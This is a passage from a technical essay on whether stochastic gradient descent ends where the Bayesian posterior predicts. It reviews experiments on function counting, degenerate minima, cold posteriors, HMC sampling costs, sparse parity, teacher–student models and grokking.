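| 0.4 | 7.5 | 16 | 370 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 31 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 58 | 9,100 |

The order is the same in every column, but from the strongest pattern to the weakest, the training time grows by a factor of three or four and the amount of data by a factor of 25. The training time also depends on the initial weights, while the posterior tie doesn't unless one changes the prior to match. An experimenter could shrink the initial weights and see whether the plateaus become longer. Large steps might make the result less clear. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), the noise from finite steps can erase some of the dependence on the starting point.

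Some abrupt changes fit neither account. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer linear network whose weights start at random. At first, the random weights hide the pattern the network is learning. Each step shrinks the random part, and at a definite time one eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix separates from the rest and reveals the pattern. With a step size of 0.01 and the paper's standard settings, its formula predicts that this happens after about 61 steps.

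The loss in this network is bowl-shaped, so it has no saddles. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a single bell curve, with no second region to jump to. The change isn't a training transition in Chen and colleagues' sense, because the weights don't move from one critical point to another. But someone tracking only the eigenvalues of a larger network could easily mistake a change like this for one.

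## Do training runs end where the posterior says?

The most direct test of the distribution claim is to train the same network thousands of times from different random weights and compare the end points with the posterior. This is hard because two runs almost never end at the same weights, even if the finished networks behave identically, and because nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network.

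### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared predictions instead of weights. In their main experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They recorded only how each trained network labelled 100 test images, and called each set of 100 labels a function. There are $2^{100}$ possible functions, or about $10^{30}$.

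The researchers trained a million networks to estimate how often SGD finds each function. They stopped each run after the first pass through the training data with no training errors, then counted how many runs produced each function.

If we draw weights at random from the prior and keep only the networks that label every training image correctly, the posterior probability of a function is the fraction of the kept networks that compute it. Almost no random network would do so, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the network with a Gaussian process. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution on any set of inputs. Conditioning that distribution on the training labels takes only linear algebra and gives another Gaussian distribution for the outputs on the test images. The researchers drew a million samples from this second distribution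 and turned each output into a label.

The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

Matching a few error rates is enough to produce part of this agreement. Mingard and colleagues found that a few of the 100 images caused most of the errors, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Suppose the network makes independent errors on three images, at rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, and always gets the rest right. Those three rates determine the probabilities of all eight functions that can occur. The experiment therefore shows mainly that SGD and the posterior give errors on the same images, at about the same rates.

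In some other experiments the overlap was smaller:

| Task | Trained networks with a shared function | Posterior samples with a shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10,000 examples | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomised | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Digits, 1,000 examples | About 40% | Not reported |
| Radar signals, 301 examples | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews, 45,000 examples | 77.0% | 54.1% |

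Some of the low figures may come from limited sampling. The film-review comparison used only 2,200 trained networks, and many of the rarer functions in one sample would be missing from another even if both came from the same distribution. But limited sampling can't explain the result with randomised labels, where the trained networks misclassified 13.4% of the test images on average and the posterior samples only 5.8%.

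These runs stopped too early for any theory of SGD's long-run behaviour to apply, so Mingard and colleagues offer a different explanation. A function's posterior probability depends on the volume of weights that compute it, while the probability that SGD finds it depends on the volume of starting weights that lead to it. If the first volume varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary with it, even if SGD distorts the relationship somewhat for each function. Randomised labels make the posterior less concentrated, so these distortions matter more.

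The distortions also affect accuracy. With a different loss function and the Adam optimiser, the average test error on the digits was 1.13% for batches of 32 and 2.67% for batches of 512. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't account for the difference.

### What the Gaussian process leaves out

A Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, and Mingard and colleagues used wide networks to stay close to that limit. They cite earlier evidence that the approximation works well for the prior of finite networks. They didn't sample the posterior of the image networks themselves.

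For the loss usually used in classification, they needed a further approximation, which underestimates the probabilities. To correct for this, they rescaled the probabilities of the functions found to add up to one. The scaling factor was 3.59 for the digits and 115,000 for the film reviews. Rescaling doesn't affect the correlation between the two sets of probabilities, but it means that the film-review comparison with this loss provides little evidence about whether their absolute sizes agree.

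A more basic limitation is that the Gaussian process approximation, which made the comparison possible, excludes the posterior jumps that the data-size and training-time claims are about. With a squared-error loss, its posterior over outputs is always a single bell curve that shifts and narrows with more examples, so it has no second region to jump to.

Two networks can also label 100 images identically but work differently inside. Counting functions would miss a jump between their regions.

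### Landscapes where SGD gets stuck

In one or two dimensions, the posterior is easy to compute without a Gaussian process. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Macé, 2024) uses models that multiply the input $x$ by a polynomial $Q(w)$ of the weights. The labels $y$ are pure noise, so the loss is $Q(w)^2$ up to constants and is lowest where $Q(w)=0$.

The gradient on a single training example is proportional to $Q'(w)\,x\,(Q(w)x-y)$. Where $Q$ is zero but its slope $Q'$ is not, the random labels keep moving the weights. At the more degenerate points, where both are zero, every example has zero gradient and SGD can't move.

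They ran thousands of SGD trajectories on four loss surfaces, where $w_0$ is a positive constant:

| Loss | Posterior for very large $n$ | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$ | Concentrates at $w_0$ | Nearly all runs reach $w_0$ |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ | Concentrates at the origin | Runs drift slowly towards the origin |
| $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$ | Concentrates at $w_0$ | Runs that start near $-w_0$ stay there |
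| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^4$ | Concentrates at the origin | Runs stop near the line $w_1=0$ |

On the first surface, the minimum at $-w_0$ is an ordinary bowl, so SGD remains noisy there and can jump the barrier. Increasing $w_0$ raises the barrier but also makes the bowl sharper and the noise stronger, so the runs escaped more easily. With uniform noise, a higher barrier would have made escape slower.

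On the second surface, noise pushes the weights off the line $w_1=0$ and they drift towards the origin, much as in Larsson's theorem. Even here, the distribution of runs after 5,000 steps did not match the posterior.

On the last two surfaces, the noise also vanishes at the less degenerate minima, so the runs stay there. This happens even on the fourth surface, where no barrier keeps them from leaving. Langevin noise would keep these runs moving.

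Training runs and the posterior do disagree, but the posterior favours its preferred points less strongly than the table implies. On the third surface, the minima have LLCs of 1/4 and 1/6, so the odds in favour of $w_0$ grow only like $n^{1/12}$. Going from 5,000 examples to 5 million less than doubles them. On the fourth surface, the origin has the same LLC as the rest of the line, 1/4, but a multiplicity of 2. Its advantage therefore grows only like $\log n$, and at a few thousand examples much of the posterior is still spread along the line.

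Like Larsson's theorem, these surfaces involve only minima with the same loss, so they don't cover typical posterior jumps. Corlouer and Macé also caution that their models are far simpler than neural networks, and that developers don't usually train large language models to convergence.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker try to build SGD's difficulty in moving around into a general theory. In open water, a diffusing particle takes four times as long to get twice as far. In wet clay it takes longer, because narrow channels and dead ends hold it up. Their theory treats the low-loss settings of a network as the pores in such a medium. Late in training, the distance $R$ that the weights have moved should then grow with time $t$ as

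$$R \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $d_s$, the spectral dimension, measures how fast SGD spreads into new weight settings. During further training of TinyStories-1M, a small language model, the exponent was 0.33, so the weights needed about eight times as many steps to get twice as far.

The formula fits this model's path very closely, but the fit shows only that the distance follows a power law. It doesn't test the role of the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated $d_s$ from the measured slope and the LLC, so the LLC cancels out when they use $d_s$ to predict the path.

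In this theory, SGD leaves a degenerate region more slowly because it has more low-loss parameter settings to move through. If the noise is uniform and the exits are equally accessible, the time to leave a region is proportional to the volume of those settings. With a loss limit of 0.01, for example, SGD would take about three times as long to leave the minimum of $w^4$ as that of $w^2$.

If SGD settles into a steady state within a region, the theory gives its density as $e^{-L(w)/D}$, with the step size absorbed into the units. $D$ measures how fast the weights diffuse there. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}$ times the prior. Raising SGD's density to the power $nD$ and multiplying by the prior therefore gives the posterior. Statisticians call this kind of change tempering. The theory sets

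$$D = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length scale over which it averages the landscape.

To test the result, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a small network 500 times to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard toy problem called two moons. They discarded the runs that didn't converge, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of SGD solutions in each cluster with the share of samples from a Langevin approximation to the posterior. The SGD solutions were more concentrated in one cluster than the posterior samples were. After tempering with $\xi = 0.5$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical, was only 0.009. If there were just two clusters, the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 57–43 split would be about this large.

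This is weaker evidence than the number alone would indicate. They chose $\xi$ by checking how it affected the divergence between the predicted and measured distributions, and with few clusters, adjusting one parameter can account for much of the match. The reference posterior wasn't independent of SGD either, because they started the Langevin sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest losses and LLCs. If the sampler stayed close to those solutions, the reference would partly reflect that choice.

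The theory also doesn't quite cover the comparison. It gives a steady state within a region where the LLC is roughly constant, which the paper expects "away from phase transitions". The steady state determines the relative density of two settings in the same region, but not how many runs end in each region. The proof that SGD's noise is nearly uniform also has a gap, because it lets the step size shrink or the batches grow, which makes all the noise smaller but no more uniform relative to its size.

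The published abstract of *Almost Bayesian* limits the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "(if it exists)". The theory doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models. With Adam on TinyStories-1M, the exponent was 0.57, above the theory's limit of 0.5 for long runs. In some runs with small batches, the weights also made large jumps, which the theory doesn't describe.

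### Cold posteriors

Experiments on how well the posterior predicts also bear on the distribution claim. Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled networks with a form of Langevin dynamics and found this average less accurate than a single network trained by SGD. They tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a text classifier on film reviews.

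Averaging networks' predicted probabilities never gives a higher loss than the average of their individual losses. So if the averaged prediction has a higher loss than a typical SGD network, the typical posterior sample must too, and SGD's end points can't be distributed like those samples. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Wenzel and colleagues tuned the image network's SGD baseline separately, with its own penalty on large weights.

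Lowering the temperature $T$ improved the Bayesian predictions, a result known as the cold posterior effect. The posterior at temperature $T$ is the ordinary posterior raised to the power $1/T$ and rescaled, so $T=1$ leaves it unchanged. For the images, predictions improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and even at $T=0.0001$ they were better than those of a single SGD network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

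Wenzel and colleagues looked for mistakes in the sampling. On small networks, where they could compare their sampler with a more exact one, the two agreed. Changing the batch size or the width of the prior didn't remove the effect. They did find that the prior was poor, since a typical network drawn from it assigned most of the photographs to the same few classes. The effect was stronger in larger networks.

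Later work points to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. Augmentation makes it unclear how many examples the dataset contains. Wenzel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that counted the data five times over, partly for this reason. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) identified augmentation as the key factor and found that the effect disappeared without it. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) reports that several other groups have confirmed that augmentation is enough to produce the effect.

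Augmentation can't fully explain the cold posterior effect, because Wenzel and colleagues also saw it in a text classifier trained without augmentation. The 2021 paper found no such effect on the film reviews using full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact sampler that needs much more computation. That suggests a problem with the original sampling, despite the checks.

Another proposal is that benchmark datasets contain unusually clear examples. If several people had to agree on a label before an image was included, that label is stronger evidence than the model assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this explains only part of the effect. The paper also reports mixed results for data-based priors, which seem to reduce the effect in smaller models and increase it in larger ones.

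### How temperature moves a jump

Temperature matters for posterior jumps because it changes how much each example counts. As in Plummer's experiments, an inverse temperature $\beta$ on the likelihood puts $n\beta$ in place of $n$. To leading order, the free energy is then

$$F = n\beta\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda\log(n\beta).$$

The invented regions A and B tie when $n\beta = 1{,}042$, so the jump comes at 1,042 examples when $\beta=1$, 521 when $\beta=2$, and 2,084 when $\beta=0.5$. Counting augmented data five times would move the jump at $\beta=1$ to about 208 examples.

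Wenzel and colleagues' cooling also raises the prior to a power, so the shift also depends on the prior. Suppose B's solution has larger weights, so a prior of width 1 adds 10 to B's free energy relative to A's. The tie is then at about 1,610 examples. Doubling only the likelihood's exponent would halve that to about 800. Cooling the whole posterior to $T=0.5$ also doubles the prior's penalty, so the tie moves only to about 1,080.

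SGD's temperature depends on the training settings. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD with uniform noise would act like Langevin sampling at a temperature proportional to the noise. The settings used earlier to illustrate Mandt and colleagues' formula for a single bowl correspond to 1,000 examples.

If the same rule held across regions, runs with these settings would be about twice as likely to end in A as in B, even with a million training examples. Halving the step size would double the effective number of examples to 2,000 and make B overwhelmingly more likely. An experimenter would see a jump when changing the step size but not when adding data. The steady state in *Almost Bayesian* is similar, because its density depends on the loss and $D$, with no separate factor of $n$. A match between SGD and a tempered posterior could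 therefore count against the data-size claim, unless the temperature fell as the dataset grew.

### Matching end points and matching jumps

Far from a jump, agreement between SGD's end points and the posterior is weak evidence about where the jump comes, because any training method that reliably reaches the dominant region will match the posterior. Near a jump, even rough agreement would be useful. If SGD's odds between A and B were within a factor of ten of the posterior's, SGD would switch between them within about 140 examples of the tie. But the evidence for this level of agreement comes from cases in which a few functions dominate the posterior. Mingard and colleagues' explanation relies on volumes that differ by many orders of magnitude, so that SGD's own biases hardly matter. At a tie, the two regions have equal posterior weight, so a small bias in SGD can decide where most runs end.

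## What exact Bayesian updating costs, and the thresholds that algorithms miss

To check whether SGD follows the posterior near a jump, we need to know where the jump is. That means calculating the posterior odds between two regions, which nobody can do for a network of useful size.

Even if someone located a jump in the posterior, training with SGD might not show it, because SGD is computationally limited. In some problems, the data are enough to determine the right answer at a much smaller sample size than gradient training needs to find it.

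### An integral over every weight

Bayes' rule gives the posterior density only up to a constant. To turn densities into probabilities, we have to divide by their total over all settings of the weights:

$$Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Evaluating the integrand at one setting of the weights takes only a pass over the data, but there are too many settings to evaluate. If we try ten values for each weight, a network with $d$ weights needs $10^d$ evaluations. For the 18 weights of the toy autoencoder, that would take about 32 years at a billion evaluations a second. Eighty weights would need roughly as many evaluations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and even small image networks have hundreds of thousands of weights.

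Trying random settings instead of a grid doesn't make the calculation feasible. Suppose a good solution needs each of the $d$ weights to lie in a particular tenth of its range. A random setting then succeeds with probability $10^{-d}$, so we would expect to try about $10^d$ settings before finding one that works. The odds are better for real networks, because many of their weights can vary freely, but almost no random setting fits a sizeable training set.

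The odds between two regions don't depend on $Z_n$, because it divides both regions' weights and cancels. But each region's posterior weight is also an integral over $d$ dimensions, so avoiding $Z_n$ doesn't make the problem any easier.

### What a sampler needs instead

Samplers avoid the integral by comparing one setting with another. In the Metropolis method, the sampler proposes a random move. If the posterior density is higher at the new setting, the sampler moves there. If the new density is 30% of the old one, it moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays. Each decision requires only the ratio of the two densities, in which $Z_n$ cancels. After enough moves, the time spent in each region is proportional to the region's posterior probability.

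Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the same test but makes much longer moves. It treats the weights as the position of a frictionless particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is dense. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the errors from using finite steps. The No-U-Turn Sampler, which Chen and colleagues used on the toy autoencoder, is a version of HMC.

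The number of moves needed can be very large. To estimate the odds between regions A and B, a chain has to cross between them many times, and the wait for a crossing can grow exponentially with the height of the barrier. If the chains never cross, the proportion of samples in each region only reflects where the chains started. Suppose B holds 99% of the posterior, but eight out of ten chains start in A and stay there. Then 80% of the samples will be in A. No single chain would reveal the mistake, because each may be sampling its own region perfectly.

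### Sixty million passes over the data

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* is probably the most thorough attempt to sample a realistic network's posterior. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a text classifier and on ResNet-20, an image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights in its standard form. They computed every gradient on the full dataset because noise from small batches would have changed the distribution they were sampling.

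For the image network, each move followed a path of 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass over 40,960 photographs. One sample took about an hour on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The researchers ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples from each and keeping the next 240. In total, this used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, enough to train about 120,000 of the SGD networks, which received 500 passes each.

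They then used new photographs to compare HMC with methods that need less compute. The last column below is the total variation distance between each method's predicted probabilities and HMC's, which is zero if they are identical and one if they don't overlap.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top answer as HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
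| Langevin sampling with batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Best of the batch samplers | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

The average of 50 SGD networks was about as close to HMC as ordinary Langevin sampling was, which gives some support to a loose version of the distribution claim. But separate HMC chains agreed with one another more closely than with the SGD average. Part of this gap may come from averaging only 50 networks. The gap was larger on deliberately corrupted photographs, where the SGD average gave the same top answer as HMC 79% of the time, compared with 86% for a separate HMC chain. The SGD average was also more accurate on these photographs, at 77% against 71% for HMC, so being closer to the posterior isn't always an advantage.

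It is still unclear whether HMC covered the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether values varied as much within each chain as across all three. For 91% of the predicted probabilities they nearly did, but for some weights the chains were clearly sampling different distributions. That could be harmless, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function, or it could mean that the chains were in different regions. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, most of the posterior could lie in regions no chain has found.

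The usual checks can't settle this. In *Position*, a paper arguing for more use of sampling, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) say that comparing weights is uninformative for networks with such symmetries and that comparing predictions can also be misleading.

Showing a jump also takes more than one posterior. In the toy autoencoder, Chen and colleagues sampled ten datasets at each of several sizes. For ResNet-20, sampling one posterior takes 12 days, at an hour per sample and 290 samples per chain, with the three chains running in parallel. Ten datasets at each of ten sizes would take over three years on the same 512 chips, or somewhat less if most of the datasets were smaller.

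### Larger networks, looser sampling

Sampling has become much cheaper since then. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) introduced a sampler up to ten times faster than earlier ones, and Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as training, provided that each chain starts from a good solution. The largest examples they list are:

| Network | Weights sampled |
|---|---|
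| ResNet-18, images | 11.2 million |
| Vision transformer, images | 22 million |
| Wide convolutional network, images | 73 million |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion |

These runs give up some of HMC's accuracy to reach this scale. The 73-million-weight network was sampled with the method from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024), which computes gradients on batches and skips the accept-or-reject test. The paper proves that the resulting error shrinks with the square of the step size if the surface curves upwards in every direction, but a neural network's surface doesn't.

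Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* supplied the two smaller image examples, measured the error on distributions where they knew the right answer. One was a bell curve in ten dimensions, much wider in some directions than in others. With exact gradients, the squared error in their measure of spread was 0.0001. Adding noise that was uneven and correlated, as batch noise tends to be, raised it to 0.5. Correcting for the noise reduced it to 0.055, still hundreds of times the error with exact gradients. For real networks they can only approximate the correction, and they acknowledge that some bias remains.

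The Llama 3 figure comes from sampling the posterior over only about 3% of the model's weights, with the rest fixed at their values from earlier training. A jump that required the fixed weights to change could not appear in these samples.

For the distribution claim, the chains' starting points matter even more than these errors. Sommer, Diao and colleagues start their chains from already trained networks, as Sommer and Rügamer recommend in general. This is a sensible way to get better predictions, but chains that stay near where they began can't independently check training. The same limitation applies to the Langevin runs that Lavie and colleagues started from Adam's end points. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling paths stay local in high dimensions and that nobody can guarantee convergence in practice.

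Sequential Monte Carlo doesn't need trained starting points. It draws a population of settings from the prior and gradually increases the influence of the data, copying the settings that fit well and dropping those that don't. In principle this also gives an estimate of $Z_n$. But if a region holds a millionth of the prior, a population of 1,000 will almost certainly start with no members there. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the method can still require too much computation to be practical for large networks.

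### What local sampling can recover

Researchers estimate the LLC from a chain that stays near one solution, so the chain doesn't need to reach others. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights and known LLCs. A Langevin sampler that adapts its step size to each weight did best.

Existing theory doesn't explain why this works. Most proofs that Langevin samplers converge assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the weights. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the assumption fails for two or more layers. On the loss $w^4$, for example, a sampler at $w=10$ with a step size of 0.01 overshoots to −30 and then to 1,050. In practice, a sampler that stays close to a solution avoids regions where the gradient is this steep, but Hitchcock and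 Hoogland regard its success as an open theoretical problem.

If we know the loss and LLC of two solutions, A and B, we can use Watanabe's formula to roughly estimate the critical sample size. But we have to find both solutions first, since we can't discover B by sampling around A. The formula also leaves out a constant for each region, which we can't get from local samples.

This constant depends partly on how many equivalent copies a solution has. Suppose a network has ten hidden units and solution B uses each for a different purpose. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to assign those purposes to the units, and each gives a copy of B. If solution A uses only five units and switches off the rest, it has 30,240 copies. B then has 120 times as many copies as A, but a chain that stays near one copy of each solution doesn't show how many others there are. Including this factor would move the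 tie between the invented regions A and B from 1,042 examples to about 755.

In that example, each unit of error in the difference between the constants moves the tie by about 60 examples. In a large network, the constants could be far bigger, so we can't reliably use local sampling to determine which of two distant solutions has the higher posterior probability.

### Getting the integral from a learning curve

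We can calculate $Z_n$ indirectly. When a Bayesian predicts the next example by averaging over the posterior, the probability they assign to the right answer is exactly $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$. Each new example therefore raises $-\log Z_n$, the free energy of the whole weight space, by the loss of that prediction. If we add up these losses from the first example onwards, we get the free energy without doing the integral.

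Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, applied this idea to trained networks. They trained 100 networks at each of about 15 dataset sizes and took the average test loss as the slope of the free energy. They then multiplied $n^2$ by the rate at which this slope falls with dataset size $n$ to get what they call the learning capacity. In a regular model it is half the number of weights, like the LLC. For an image network with 298,542 weights, they estimated a capacity of about 5,800.

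A posterior jump should appear as an obvious spike in such a curve. For the invented regions A and B, the capacity is about 2 well below the tie and about 5 well above it, matching the two LLCs. At the tie it reaches about 83, because the test loss suddenly falls from A's level to B's. But Chen, Chang and Chaudhari's method would have smoothed over such a spike, because they fitted a curve that rises steadily from one plateau to another and their larger dataset sizes were far apart.

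Their calculation also uses trained networks in place of posterior samples, so using the result to test whether SGD follows the posterior would compare SGD with itself. They also averaged the losses of individual networks, whereas the identity requires the loss of the averaged prediction. They report similar results from a sampling method, which gives some support to the capacity estimate but doesn't show that either method would detect a jump.

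### Enough data, but not enough computation

Even if we had the exact posterior, SGD might not follow it. Sparse parity, a standard problem in learning theory, shows why. Each input is a string of $n$ bits, written as plus or minus one, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner has to find out which $k$ bits matter. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible rules.

Let the prior give each rule the same probability. A wrong rule matches a random example's label half the time, so each example eliminates about half the wrong rules that are left:

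| Examples | Wrong rules left, on average | Typical posterior probability of the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 5% |
| 12 | 4.8 | 21% |
| 15 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 99% |

The posterior moves to the right rule at around 14 examples. In general the threshold is about $k\log n$, so doubling the number of bits $n$ adds only a few examples.

This posterior is over candidate rules, whereas a network's is over weights, and a network's prior doesn't favour products of three bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that the chance of a random network resembling such a rule shrinks exponentially with $n$. Suppose that chance is $2^{-50}$ here, and a random network matches the labels of $m$ examples by luck with probability $2^{-m}$. The rule would then become the better explanation only after about 50 examples, which is well above 14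 but still very few.

Gradient training is much slower, because a nearly right guess predicts the labels no better than a completely wrong one. If the secret bits are 1, 2 and 3, the product of bits 1, 2 and 7 matches the labels only half the time. A learner that receives only noisy averages over the data therefore has to do something close to trying every combination. According to Barak and colleagues, it needs on the order of $n^k$ such averages, which is 125,000 for 50 bits and 3 relevant ones. Gradient descent has the same kind of limit unless its gradients are very accurate.

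Other algorithms can do better. If all the labels are correct, each gives a linear equation about which bits belong to the rule, and a little over 50 examples give a computer enough equations to solve for it. This method breaks down when some labels are wrong. If one in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 equations are all correct is 0.5%, and for 500 equations it is about $10^{-23}$. Wrong labels hardly affect the posterior, because about 27 examples still carry enough information to pick out one rule from 19,600.

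A computer can easily check 19,600 rules one by one, but the number of rules grows quickly. With $n = 1{,}000$ bits, of which $k = 10$ are relevant, there are about $10^{23}$ rules, and 78 correctly labelled examples would be enough to single one out. If some labels are wrong, the number of examples needed rises only modestly. But computer scientists have conjectured since 2003 that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows like a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on this conjecture.

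If the conjecture is right, sampling the posterior must be as hard as finding the rule, because a single sample would usually reveal it. A better sampler would therefore not find the posterior jump in problems like this one.

### What happens on the plateau

SGD does eventually learn sparse parity. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of small network on fresh examples, using inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to 4 were relevant. With a suitable step size, every kind learned the rule within 100,000 steps from some random starts, though not all. In almost all of them, the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

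None of a million runs finished almost immediately, as a few lucky ones would have if SGD were searching at random. The finishing time depended mostly on the initial weights and very little on which examples SGD drew. While the error was flat, the weights on the relevant bits were already growing steadily.

They trace this to a small signal in the gradient. A neuron switches on when the sum of its inputs passes some threshold. The gradient for the weight on input $i$ depends on the average of the label times that input over the examples where the neuron is on. If input $i$ is one of the three relevant bits, multiplying the label by it cancels that bit and leaves a product of the other two. Otherwise, the result is a product of four bits. The neuron's on/off state correlates slightly with products of two inputs and even less with products of four, so the relevant weights grow a little faster.

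Barak and colleagues show that, for a simple starting point, the difference shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. With $n = 50$ bits, of which $k = 3$ are relevant, it would be of order 1/50. Detecting it would take on the order of 2,500 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one rule after 20 examples.

This is a problem for the training-time claim, at least when training uses fresh data. With batches of 32, SGD has used 64 examples after two steps. By then the posterior over rules has settled, and so has the posterior over weights if the rough count above is right, but almost the whole plateau is still to come. The sudden drop in error therefore can't be the moment when the data start to favour the rule.

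The data-size claim is also inaccurate here, but how inaccurate depends on how SGD uses the data. Barak and colleagues found that SGD with weight decay could also learn parities from far fewer than $n^k$ examples by going over them many times.

SGD can need more examples than a network's posterior threshold, but it could also need fewer. In the rough count, a posterior over weights needs about 50 examples because the prior gives sparse rules so little probability. A training method that favoured sparse rules more strongly than the prior does could succeed with fewer.

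### When the old solution stays stable

Similar gaps appear in teacher–student models, where the unknowns are the weights of an actual network. A teacher network with random weights labels the data, and a student with the same architecture tries to recover those weights. Physicists have studied these models for decades because they can calculate the posterior when the network has very many inputs and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of inputs.

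In *The Committee Machine* (2018), Aubin, Maillard and colleagues analysed a two-layer version, in which the hidden units vote on the answer. They compared the lowest achievable error with the error of approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm designed for such problems. The two were the same in many settings. In others, there was enough data to achieve a low error but the algorithm didn't reach it, which they took as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm could.

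A first-order transition can produce such a gap. The posterior jumps to the new valley, where the student's weights resemble the teacher's, but the old valley remains until the dataset reaches some larger size. An algorithm that starts with no information about the teacher begins in the old valley and may stay there until that valley disappears.

The gap between those two sizes determines how useful the posterior's threshold is as a forecast. In Lavie and colleagues' approximate landscape for softmax attention, the gap was only about 20 sequences. In sparse parity, the two thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and this factor grows with the number of bits.

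SGD's success seems to depend largely on partial credit, meaning useful feedback for learning part of the answer. In Abbe and colleagues' staircase, each product that SGD learns makes the next easier to find. Language might be mostly like this, with common words and short phrases making harder patterns easier to learn. Barak and colleagues leave open the extent to which real language and programming tasks contain subtasks like sparse parity, where the learner gets no useful feedback until it has the whole answer.

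## Grokking: a sudden change while the dataset stays fixed

Small networks that learn modular addition can get every training example right long before they can handle new ones. With a modulus of 53, the task is addition on a clock face with 53 hours. A typical experiment trains on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers and tests on the rest. The network soon answers all the training pairs correctly but still gets most of the test pairs wrong. Thousands of training steps later, its test accuracy climbs quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues described this effect in 2022 and named it grokking.

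Grokking is a hard case for the training-time claim. The network trains on the same 1,123 pairs throughout, so the exact posterior stays the same and cannot jump during the run. The delay in test accuracy must come from how training moves the weights. The toy autoencoder also had a fixed dataset, but each of its transitions clearly lowered the training loss. In grokking, the training loss is usually close to zero well before test accuracy improves.

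### A posterior that has already moved

A looser link is still possible. Perhaps the posterior for 1,123 pairs already favours the generalising region, and training takes a long time to get there. Pure water can stay liquid for hours at −10 °C, even though ice is more stable, because freezing has to start from a tiny crystal and most such crystals melt again. If grokking is similar, we could use the posterior to predict where a long run will end but not how long it will take.

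The free energy formula gives a reason to expect this. When two regions both fit the training data almost perfectly, their loss terms nearly cancel and the LLC decides between them. At 1,123 examples, an LLC that is lower by 1 makes a region about 1,100 times as probable. (In the regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues, which moved the opposite way, from a general method to a specialised one, the specialised method had the lower loss.)

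But the formula assumes that each region's best solution stays the same as the dataset grows. A memorising solution changes, because memorising another pair requires different weights, while the rule for addition is the same for any number of pairs. So we might expect the posterior to favour memorising when there are few pairs and to jump to the general rule when there are enough. We then need to know whether the datasets in grokking experiments are larger than the size at which the posterior jumps.

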